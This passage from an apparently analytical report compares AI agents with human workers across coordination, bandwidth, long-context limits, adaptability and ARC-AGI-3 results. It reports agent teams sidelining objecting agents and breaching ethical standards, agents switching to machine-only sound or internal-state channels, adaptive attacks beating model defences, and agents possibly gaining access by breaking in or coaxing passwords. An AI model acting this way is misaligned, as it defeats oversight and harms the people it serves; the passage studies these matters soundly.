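Teams of agents can also get around an individual agent's objections. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated consultancy whose clients wanted advice on matters such as making a bank's loans more profitable. When some agents refused to take part in a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Over 12 tasks, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on the ethical standards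 their developer had trained them to follow. Testing one copy of an agent therefore doesn't show how many copies will behave together.

### Shared blind spots

Copies also tend to make the same choices, even when they would do better to differ. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two resources, A and B. The group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. The agents' instructions contained the same number in one condition and a different number for each agent in another. With one of the models, giving agents different numbers hardly changed how many chose A overall (158 of 216, compared with 160), but it mixed the choices within each group, and nine of the 24 groups finished every job.

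Shared mistakes are a bigger problem when copies check each other. Suppose nine reviewers each judge a contract correctly 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time, so the owner pays nine times as much without gaining any accuracy.

Real copies fall in between. A fresh copy can catch a mistake because it hasn't followed the reasoning that misled the first one, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it. But GPT-5 failed every time on a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks, and more copies of it would probably not have solved them.

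Uniformity also helps attackers. A message that tricks one copy into revealing a password will probably work on the other 99,999, whereas a con artist has to fool each bank clerk separately.

Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much copies of an agent can gain from real teamwork. They point out that human groups benefit from having members with different specialities, whereas AI groups today often benefit mainly from doing more work in parallel.

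An owner can get more variety by mixing models from different developers. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes a system in which agents from several model families chose their own research directions and built a shared scientific literature without a central coordinator. The agents obtained new results on five mathematical problems, including new ways to arrange 604 equal balls in eleven-dimensional space so that they all touch one central ball.

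An owner who mixes agents from different developers can be less sure that they will all interpret a goal in the same way, because they have been trained differently. The case for perfect co-operation between copies depends on that shared interpretation.

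## Measuring input and output

People read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). At that rate, *War and Peace* takes about 40 hours, while some language models can take in the whole book in a single request. We need one unit to compare people and agents at reading, talking, typing and steering. The usual unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

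### The human channel

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second. One of their examples is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit (after a "q", for instance, the next letter is hardly ever a surprise). With five characters to a word, the typist's rate is:

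2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Random letters would carry more information each, but typists slow down sharply when they have to copy them.

The rate is low even when people are only taking in information, so slow fingers don't explain it. One champion inspected a scrambled Rubik's Cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the champion took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits a second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards is about 18 bits a second, and a professional player of the video game StarCraft manages about 10. The light-sensitive cells in one eye can send 1.6 billion bits a second, so the brain discards nearly everything the eye picks up.

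Estimates of how fast people take in and produce information are rough. Zheng and Meister's table gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 39 for speaking and 13 for listening, even though speakers and listeners process the same words. Much of the gap between speaking and listening comes from the method of counting. The speaking figure is calculated as if each syllable could be predicted only from the one before it, while the listening figure takes into account everything a person could guess from the longer context.

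The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit of ten bits a second seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the estimate leaves those signals out because it counts only choices that change the outcome of a task. Turning one face of a Rubik's Cube therefore counts as picking one move from a few, however much finger coordination it takes. This makes the estimate a reasonable baseline for office work, but it omits most of what physical work involves, such as carrying a full tray.

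Brain implants might speed up human input and output. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink exists to do this, because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that, even with an implant, Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would be fast enough for him. Jiang expects implants to bring real gains, especially for people whose natural means of communicating are damaged, but thinks the gains will shrink once the main limit is how fast people can decide what to say.

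### The agent's channel

Measuring an agent's input and output means finding how much text or sensor data it takes in per second, how much it puts out per second, how many conversations or machines it can handle at once, and which permissions it holds.

Output is the easiest to calculate. A token is about four characters long and carries about 4 bits, so a copy that writes 100 tokens a second puts out 400 bits a second, forty times the human figure. This repeats the typing comparison from the section on speed, using different units and a faster typist, so counting it as a separate advantage would count the same lead twice.

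The figure also overstates the usable output. In the Bun rewrite, only about one token in 69 ended up in the program, so each copy produced about 6 bits of finished code a second, less than the typist produces. Programmers also produce far less than 10 bits of finished code a second, because they spend most of the day reading and thinking, so a fair comparison would count only finished work for both agents and programmers.

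When an agent writes for a person, the person's reading speed limits how much they can take in. Someone who reads at 40 bits a second can keep up with only a tenth of what one copy of the agent writes. In the other direction, *Leverage Laws* (2026) puts the limit on what a person can tell an agent at about 20 bits a second, the rate of speech. The agent can get more across by drawing a diagram instead of writing a paragraph, but this doesn't help the person explain what they want any faster.

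Raw input is an even more misleading measure. A high-definition video stream carries about 5 million bits a second, so an agent watching forty cameras takes in about 200 million bits a second. If the only event all night is a fox crossing the car park, the useful information fits in one sentence. In the extract that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom suggested adding millions of sensors to a machine intelligence. The sensors would help only if the machine could pick out the few readings that mattered.

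A person can follow only one conversation at a time. An airline's AI system can answer a thousand calls at once, but usually by giving each call to a separate copy, which counts as modularity. A single agent would have an input and output advantage if it followed all the calls together, so that one passenger's report of a closed runway changed what it told the other 999 a moment later.

### Very long inputs

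A model's context window is the most text it can work with at one time. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compares several models' windows with famous books. *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens long, and the window of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol holds 1.05 million. Even when a book fits in the window, the model may not be able to use all of it.

Models are now very good at finding a single stated fact in a long text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on two harder skills, with inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. One was tracking changes, such as which cup hides a ball after a long series of swaps. The other was learning a pattern, such as a chess player's style, from many examples. As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, scores on these skills fell by as much as 80%, while scores for finding facts stayed fairly steady. At 512,000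 tokens, leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, often did no better on the cup task than a simple guessing strategy.

The results for patterns are more surprising, because extra examples should make a pattern easier to learn. Some models improved at first, but most got worse as the input grew. One model had to predict market movements from a long list of examples. In the first two, the answer matched the last number in the data. The model treated this as a general rule and didn't use the remaining examples.

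Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code on the tracking tasks. An agent at work could write a short program to track the cups without mistakes. The low scores therefore reflect what a model can do without tools, and people would also want pencil and paper to track thousands of swaps. Finding patterns is harder to hand over to a program because someone first has to work out what the program should look for.

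Models also struggle to connect facts scattered through a long text. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) gave eight models descriptions of scientific papers and asked whether a chain of citations linked one paper to another. When the chain was 16 or 32 papers long, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than chance, mostly because they answered "no". Every link was in the text, but the models seem to have stopped searching too soon. Telling them to reason for longer didn't reliably help.

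*General Decision Models* (2026) reports that three models were least accurate when the evidence was near the middle of the input. One of them, Jev, was also less accurate on longer texts. Its accuracy was 93.5% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% on texts of around 20,000. The longer texts came with different questions, which may have been harder, so length may not explain the whole drop.

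Agents can avoid many of these problems by reading less at once. Belcak and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol regularly condense what they had read and done into short notes, so they rarely worked with more than about 50,000 tokens. The models lost little or no accuracy on a wide range of tasks, including fixing software and answering questions about long documents. Short inputs are also cheaper. On three other models, writing a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

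An agent that works this way finds a file, reads a few pages, makes a note and moves on, like a historian in an archive. It reads far faster than a historian, which is a large advantage when a lawsuit involves a million emails. But it can miss a connection between two emails if its notes on the first left out the detail that links them.

### Agents that don't use words

Two agents have no obvious reason to communicate at a human pace. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents spoke English until each confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to modem-like sounds that no person could follow. The sound protocol was only roughly as fast as speech, though it looked like a leap in bandwidth. It carried about 8 to 16 characters a second, while a person speaking at 150 words a minute gets through about 12.

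AI agents could exchange much more information by sending each other their internal states instead of text. Before a model picks each token, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. One list might contain 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most 17 bits, so sending the list instead would transmit nearly 4,000 times as many.

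The measured gains are far smaller. In October 2025 Fu and colleagues described a method called Cache-to-Cache, in which one model passes another the numbers it stored while reading a question. Pairs of models that communicated this way were about 3% to 5% more accurate than pairs that exchanged text, and about twice as fast. Most of the extra bits evidently didn't help with the answer, or the receiving model couldn't use them.

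Different models also store information differently, so Fu and colleagues had to train a small network to translate between them. Bostrom foresaw this problem in 2014, when he wrote that direct memory transfer needs a standard format. Copies of the same model already share a format, so they could probably exchange internal states more easily than different models could.

### AlphaStar's fast hands

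In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional players 5–0 each at StarCraft II, a game in which players build an economy and command an army in real time. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar had averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent, and attributed the wins to its strategy.

Critics replied that AlphaStar exceeded its average in short bursts of up to about 1,500 actions a minute. In battle, it could pull each wounded soldier back at the last moment, on several fronts at once. Many of a human player's clicks are also needless repeats, while nearly all of AlphaStar's had an effect. AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, whereas people have to move a camera. A version that had to use the camera lost a live game to one of the two professionals, though a single game is weak evidence.

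DeepMind then tightened the limits. The original rules allowed up to 50 actions in any five seconds (a rate of 600 a minute). The version that DeepMind tested later in 2019 had to use the camera and could give at most 22 commands in five seconds, although one command could combine up to three ordinary actions. It ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's European server. This is an excellent result, but it doesn't show that AlphaStar could outplay the best professionals, and part of its apparent superiority in January had come from the looser limits on its actions.

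Zheng and Meister say that machines are allowed to play people at StarCraft only if their rate of actions is limited to what people can sustain. Such limits are right for measuring quality of thought but wrong for predicting who would win a real contest, such as a cyberattack, where nobody limits the rate of actions.

### Racing drones and clumsy robots

In a drone race, pilots steer small aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. In 2023 Swift, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a tournament in Abu Dhabi, using a single forward-facing camera.

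Drone racing suits a computer because the output is simple and has to be fast. Human pilots and the program, Swift, both control the drone with only four numbers, one for thrust and three for rotation. Swift responded to what it sensed in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot. At 80 kilometres an hour, a drone travels four metres in those extra 180 milliseconds. Swift also had a motion sensor, while the pilots had only the video. But it had trained for one course, and a change in the lighting could have confused it. Human pilots cope with new lighting and can often fly on after a crash.

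General-purpose robots are much further behind. A hand has more than twenty joints, and a robot that folds laundry must handle cloth that falls differently each time. Developers can simulate a drone's flight accurately enough to train it through millions of attempts, but crumpled cloth is harder to simulate. Developers also have no record of human hand movements comparable in size to the trillions of words that people have written.

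Robots can fail to take in even a simple instruction. Xie and Alanwar trained a robot-control model on scenes in which each arrangement of objects always went with the same task. When they asked for a different task, the model never did it. It succeeded 97% of the time in a scene where only the instruction identified the task, so it could follow instructions but had learned to ignore them when the scene seemed to indicate what to do. A second model, π0.5, did the requested task in 28% of the trials that asked for a different task, and completed neither the old task nor the new one in 42%.

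These tests covered two models and were chosen to expose a particular weakness, and robots do useful work in factories where little changes. But the contrast with racing fits Sauerbrei's objection. People are slow at making deliberate choices, where agents have the advantage, but extremely good at controlling their bodies, which the figure of 10 bits a second doesn't include.

### Does a narrow channel help people think?

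The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that humans benefit from their limited capacity to communicate. As Genewein and colleagues summarise his argument, people can think far more than they can say, so they have to form deep models of the world and of each other, and condense what they know into abstractions. For example, an engineer can say "the bridge is unsafe" instead of listing a page of measurements. A machine that could send all the measurements might never need the concept of safety, and so might never form it.

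Some experiments with people support the first half of this. Xie and Alanwar describe pairs of people who had to identify the same abstract figure repeatedly. They shortened a long description of someone skating with both arms out in front to "the ice skater". In other experiments, volunteers passed an invented language from one learner to the next. The language developed reusable parts, like words in a sentence, only when it had to be both easy to compress and able to express many meanings.

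Abstract thinking doesn't depend on continued communication. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language after brain damage, can still do algebra and work out what others believe. But they learned these skills before the damage, so their cases don't show whether anyone could develop them without a narrow channel such as language.

AI systems are a better test of whether forming abstractions requires a narrow channel for communication. Language models could have borrowed our abstractions from the human writing they learn from, but AlphaZero learned chess without human games or any need to explain itself, and it still formed concepts that grandmasters could learn from. A system can therefore form abstractions without such a channel, at least in chess.

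Training may create a different bottleneck. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, learns from 15 trillion tokens. The model takes up 0.2 terabytes, while the text, at 4 bits a token, contains about 7.5 terabytes of information. The model can't memorise all the text, so it has to find regularities that cover many cases. Lawrence may be right that scarcity produces abstractions but wrong that communication has to be what is scarce.

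His worry is more convincing when a model is given a lot of new material after training. The model that copied the last number from two examples was given plenty of evidence and still didn't form the right general idea. Genewein and colleagues also doubt that a model trained only on writing from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. Nobody has run that experiment on a large scale, and AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of its world, which a physicist doesn't have.

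### Accounts, tools and machines

Permissions have no natural unit, but they often matter more than bandwidth. An instruction to a bank needs about 20 digits, or 66 bits, to specify the account and the amount. At 400 bits a second, an agent could order six payments a second, while a person at 10 bits a second would need about seven seconds for one. But the agent can't pay anyone until it has access to an account, and once it does, it could empty the account in seven seconds even at a person's speed.

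The same model can have very different reach in two companies. One might let it read the public website and draft replies for staff to send. The other might give it the customer database, a credit card with a $50,000 limit and control of the warehouse robots. To measure an agent's reach, an auditor would list the accounts it can use, the amount it can spend, the machines it can operate and the actions that need someone's approval.

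Such a list gives only a minimum, because a skilled agent could gain more access by breaking into computers or persuading an employee to share a password. But most agents today get their accounts, tools and machines from the people who deploy them.

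## Measuring adaptability

An agent with a login and permissions still has to learn how its workplace runs. Suppose it answers the phones at a hospital where one surgeon never operates on Fridays. The agent can learn this during a call and use it for the rest of that call, and it can keep the fact for later calls through notes or retraining. Months later, the hospital may switch to a newer model that understands surgical timetables better from the start. Today's agents are strongest at learning within a task and weakest at building up experience across tasks.

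### Learning on three time scales

In-context learning means learning from whatever is in a model's context window during one task. The model's parameters stay the same, but all the text in the window can influence each new token. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described part of the mechanism in 2022. Components they named induction heads find an earlier appearance of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. After reading "Dr Okafor is away on Fridays", for example, the model is more likely to follow "Dr" with "Okafor". This takes seconds and needs only one example. But the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, and models make more mistakes as their inputs grow.

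In continual learning, an agent carries lessons from one task to the next. The simplest method is a file of notes that the agent reads before each call. Notes work well for facts like Dr Okafor's Fridays but less well for skills, just as a page of advice on calming angry callers doesn't replace practice. The agent also has to recognise what will be useful later and look it up at the right moment.

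Retraining puts the lesson into the parameters, so the agent doesn't have to look it up. The training program compares the model's answer with the right one and nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Because the same parameters serve many skills, a nudge that helps with a new skill can damage an old one. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then taught it to add two. It soon got the earlier sums wrong, a failure researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

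A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how training on a new job can make a model lose an old skill. Suppose the model does its old job correctly whenever a + b = 10, and both parameters start at 5. The new job requires a = 8. Training on the new job alone raises a to 8 and leaves b at 5, so the sum is 13 and the model can no longer do the old job correctly. Setting a to 8 and b to 2 would have worked for both jobs, but nothing in the new examples pushed b down.

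Mixing old examples into the new training usually helps, though it costs more and the developer needs to have kept the old data. An add-on file leaves the original parameters unchanged, but someone has to choose the right one for each job. Learning everything together can also cause "negative transfer", in which skills compete for the same parameters and each ends up worse than if the model had learned it separately (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026).

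The slowest change comes with a new generation of model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these increase developers' effective computing power roughly tenfold each year. AI systems now do some of the research behind these gains. However, a new model doesn't retain what its predecessor learned at the hospital unless it receives the predecessor's notes or the developer trains it on records of the work.

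### Skill and the efficiency of learning

AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to learn chess, far more than any grandmaster could play in a lifetime. It plays better than any grandmaster, but it learned much less from each game. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns from experience, which he called "skill-acquisition efficiency". A developer can make a system skilled at almost any single task with enough practice data or hand-written rules, so skill alone shows little about how well the system would cope with something new.

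In simplified form, Chollet scores a system that reaches a given level of skill by averaging this ratio over many tasks:

efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

A test is harder the more it differs from anything the learner has practised. Prior knowledge matters. If two students get the same mark in Portuguese after three months of lessons, but one grew up speaking Spanish, the other learned more.

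Nobody can yet measure a language model's prior knowledge and a person's on the same scale. Chollet's tests avoid this problem by relying only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can block each other. The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, required test-takers to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

### Unfamiliar games

The third version replaces the puzzles with games, which the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by Chollet, describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". They are turn-based, so fast reflexes don't help. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the foundation made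 these harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. This is what it means by saying that people can solve 100% of the games, so a typical person may not be able to solve them all. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. Like METR's time estimates, the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up.

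If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the agent takes a moves, the agent scores:

(h / a)²

Agents earn a small bonus for using fewer moves than people, and later levels count for more. An agent that finishes every level in twice as many moves as people scores only 25%. One that needs ten times as many would score 1%, although in practice the foundation stops most agents at five times the human number of moves. A low score can thus come from an agent that fails most levels or from one that solves many of them in far more moves than people need.

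In March 2026, the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By November, three companies had models that scored above 97%. The table combines ARC Prize's published results with scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. It covers two setups. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes, while in the other it also keeps its earlier reasoning.

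| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The gap between the last two columns comes from memory, since the parameters are the same in both. OpenAI had already noticed this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup threw away the model's reasoning after every move, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no model had officially got past the first.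 ARC Prize replied that it uses a common setup to compare different companies' models fairly. That is a good reason to rank models by the standard scores, but the higher scores are better for comparing models with people, who don't forget their reasoning between moves.

When its reasoning was kept, GPT-6 Astra took fewer moves than the median person tested on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that the model wrote out each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning. In the standard setup, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum also reduced the number of moves it took, increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%, and cut the cost from about $48,000 to $26,000.

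The score counts moves but not thinking or money. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human testers received at most $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved. That comes to about $20 a game, roughly a seventeenth of Astra's cost.

The models' early failures may have been partly due to trouble perceiving the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games using short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level, and people no longer finished in fewer moves. The text games couldn't copy the spatial puzzles exactly, so they may also have been easier. The foundation cites evidence that perception wasn't the problem. With software for managing its history, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97% on one public game, although it saw the same frames. On another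 game, it stayed at 0% with the same software.

That second result is also a reason to be wary of software built with particular games in mind. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against earlier play, and use it to plan. The models reached 99% without retraining. But the researchers used the easier public games, and they reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result.

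Models can also learn about a test in training. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, its reasoning used the test's colour code, in which 3 stands for green, though nobody had given it the code. It had evidently seen similar puzzles in training. Private games stop a model from memorising the answers to ARC-AGI-3, but they don't show how much it has practised on similar games. Some of the human testers had presumably played a lot of video games too.

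The private scores are still strong evidence that the best agents learn unfamiliar rules at least as efficiently as ordinary people, if efficiency is measured by the number of moves, regardless of how much thinking they take. Successful human attempts lasted about eight minutes, so the test covers only the shortest time scale and doesn't show whether an agent would be better at its thousandth game than at its first.

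### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, want speed of learning to replace general intelligence as the field's main goal. They define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as the capacity to learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills, which they argue can be tested on any new task, without the complete list of skills that no one could ever write.

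Like Yampolskiy, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people aren't general, because evolution prepared them for only a narrow range of tasks. In their view, machines should specialise too, with one system to predict protein structures and another to fold laundry. They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats every other when averaged over all possible problems.

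Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agrees with him. On their view, a brain could learn anything a computer can, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people never have enough of these. Both points can be true, but an employer who has to retrain staff by the autumn has little use for what a brain could learn in unlimited time.

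The theorem supports specialisation less than it seems to. Nearly all possible problems are random noise, which no method can learn, but the problems people care about have a lot in common. A method that exploits what they share can do well on most of them. AlphaFold is a successful specialist, but the same general models now write software and prove theorems.

Goldfeder and colleagues also doubt that models that write one token at a time can adapt well over long tasks, because errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of being wrong, the chance that n tokens are all correct is (1 − e)^n. For 10,000 tokens with an error rate of 0.1%, that is about 1 in 22,000. But this calculation doesn't account for correcting mistakes. The agents that rewrote Bun made thousands of mistakes in hundreds of millions of tokens, then found and fixed them.

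Speed of learning can reflect what an agent already knew, a problem that Chollet's ratio avoids. An agent might master Danish tax law in an hour because its training data covered the subject heavily, while another that starts from nothing might need a week. The first is more useful to a Danish accountant, but the second may adapt faster to a law that nobody has written about yet. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful, so two testers could rank the same systems differently by choosing different tasks.

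### Fifty thousand times as many words

Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of 20. A model's training set of 15 trillion tokens contains about 11 trillion words, roughly 50,000 times as many.

The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the person has had 20 years of seeing and touching things as well as reading, and has a brain shaped by evolution. The model has also learned dozens of languages and a good deal of medicine and law. Even so, it learns very inefficiently from text by Chollet's standard.

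That inefficiency matters less once the model has been copied. If its owner runs 50,000 copies, the model has used about as many words per copy as one person has. With 100,000 copies, it has used half as many per copy.

The same reasoning applies to money. Let L be the cost of teaching a skill to the model once and l the cost of teaching it to one person. If installing the new version costs almost nothing, the model is cheaper whenever the number of workers n satisfies:

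n > L / l

Suppose an officer takes a week to learn a new customs procedure, at a cost of $2,000, and retraining a model to the same standard costs $1 million. Retraining the model is cheaper if more than 500 officers would need to learn the procedure. Training people would cost $40 million for a customs service with 20,000 officers, but $100,000 for a small port with 50, a tenth of the cost of retraining the model.

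Taking time into account can reverse the result. All the officers can take the course in the same week, whereas the model might take two months to retrain and test. If the procedure changes every month, the retrained model will always be out of date. The operator would do better to put the new rules into every copy's instructions and save retraining for skills that stay useful for years. Slow learning by one system is therefore better than fast learning by individuals when many workers need the same lasting skill, but worse when the skill is local or short-lived.

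### Learning from every copy's work

Copies can also learn from each other's experience. Suppose a fault in an accounting program causes one support call in 40,000. A technician who takes 2,000 calls a year will see it about once in 20 years. Ten thousand copies that each take 40 calls a day will see it about ten times a day. If they pool what they learn, every copy could know the solution by the end of the first day.

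Copies of an agent can pool what they learn through shared records, such as a database of faults and repairs. People can read and correct these records, but one wrong entry can mislead thousands of copies. In a system described earlier, agents from several model families built up a shared scientific literature, which shows that shared records can support difficult work.

The other method combines changes to the parameters. If three copies learn from different experiences and compute changes of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1 to the same parameter, the system adds the average, +0.1, to that parameter in every copy. Large models already train this way, with thousands of chips processing different text and averaging their corrections. Google has used the method for its phone keyboard since the late 2010s. Each phone learns from what its owner types and sends back only the parameter changes, which Google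 combines to improve the keyboard's predictions for everyone.

Averaging works badly when the copies have learned opposite things. If one client writes dates with the day first and another with the month first, their corrections partly cancel out. Local habits like these belong in separate notes for each client. A hospital may also be unable to share its records with the developer, let alone with the developer's other customers.

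Training AI systems on data from their everyday use has progressed furthest where users give instant feedback. In 2025 the software company Cursor described how it retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on which suggestions people accepted. It could release a new version and collect the data for the next training step in about two hours. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Feedback can be much slower in other fields. A hospital, for example, may wait months to learn whether an agent gave good advice.

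*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) combines both methods on a small scale for agents that work over many steps. Each agent writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts into its own files while it plays. The system also records complete runs, which can later be used to train the model. The system scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using one graphics card and no internet access. Frieder credits many design choices together, so we can't tell from the score how much the recorded experience contributed. The agents also didn't update one another's parameters during the test games.

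### Opponents who adapt

An agent could be excellent at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and still lose a contest for power. The rules of those games stay the same after a player works them out, whereas human opponents will try another tactic when they see that one has stopped working.

One option is to play a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each. The random strategy breaks even on average, while always playing paper wins 25 more rounds per hundred than it loses. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, paper loses every round. An adaptive player has to exploit the opponent's habit and also notice the switch in time to respond.

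The poker program Pluribus beat elite professionals while taking the cautious approach of not adjusting to their habits. This works in poker because good fixed strategies exist and a computer can find them. Nobody knows of a comparable strategy for running a company or fighting an election.

A fixed strategy with a hidden flaw is much more vulnerable. Kellin Pelrine beat a Go program in 14 of 15 games with the same trick, which kept working because the program learned nothing between games. Developers later trained Go programs to resist the known attacks, but Tseng and colleagues reported in 2024 that newly trained attackers could still beat every defence they tested.

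Language models have the same weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) examined 12 published defences against people tricking models into breaking their rules. Most had reportedly stopped almost all attacks in their original tests, but those tests used attackers who didn't adapt. When the researchers designed attacks around each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

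These results also show AI systems adapting well when they attack, because programs searched for the weaknesses in the Go tests and in many of the language model tests. An attacker can try thousands of variations against a defender whose parameters don't change. An agent's adaptability in a contest therefore depends on how well it learns and whether it can update sooner than its opponent.

Learning within a task could let an agent respond during the contest, but only if the agent acts on what it notices. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game in which two players do best by taking turns getting their preferred option. GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate, yet it kept choosing its own favourite. It did better when the researchers told it to predict the partner's move before choosing. GPT-4 is several generations old, and the agents that now master ARC-AGI-3 may do this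 without being told.

A direct test would have an agent play a long series of games against experts who can study its earlier ones. If the agent wins 90 of the first hundred games and 40 of the last hundred, the experts have adapted faster. Researchers should run the series twice, once wiping the agent's notes after each game and once keeping them, to see how much its memory helps.

Real opponents can also change the rules. A bank's fraud team that detects an unusual pattern of payments can freeze accounts or require a phone call before each transfer. An agent making those payments would then have to work out rules that nobody had explained, which is the skill ARC-AGI-3 measures. But the fraud team would keep working while the agent experimented, and each failed attempt could reveal more about what the agent was trying to do.

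## Adding the advantages together

One way to combine the five advantages is to ask how many ordinary workers a group of agents could match. This gives an amount of thinking work:

thinking work = copies × speed × hours × quality

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a coding agent, each working four times as fast as an engineer, which is roughly the speed of one copy in the Bun rewrite. The copies work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as many as an engineer on a 40-hour week. If 60% of what they finish is as good as the engineer's work and the rest is useless, they do the work of about 100,000 engineers (10,000 × 4 × 4.2 × 0.6). The 60% is an assumption, but a manager could measure the actual share by having engineers check a random sample.

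Adaptability and input/output have no factors of their own because they contribute by improving the other factors. An agent that reads a million emails in an hour finishes sooner, and one that learns a client's habits makes fewer mistakes the following week.

It is easy to count the same advantage twice. By Sumner's estimate, the Bun rewrite was 33 times as fast as a human team would have been, but that figure already includes the effect of using 64 copies, so multiplying 33 by 64 would count the copies twice.

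The formula also treats copies, speed and quality as interchangeable, but often they aren't. Ten copies at normal speed have the same total as one copy at ten times the speed, but on a job that can't be divided, they finish no sooner than a single copy at normal speed. Greater numbers can't always make up for weaker judgement either. Kasparov, for example, won a chess game against 50,000 people playing together. The total is most useful for jobs that divide easily and that an ordinary worker could do given enough time.

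### From thinking work to output

Even an accurate total is only an input. A hundred thousand engineers who share one test machine will spend most of their time queuing for it. Economists often use this formula for such cases:

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

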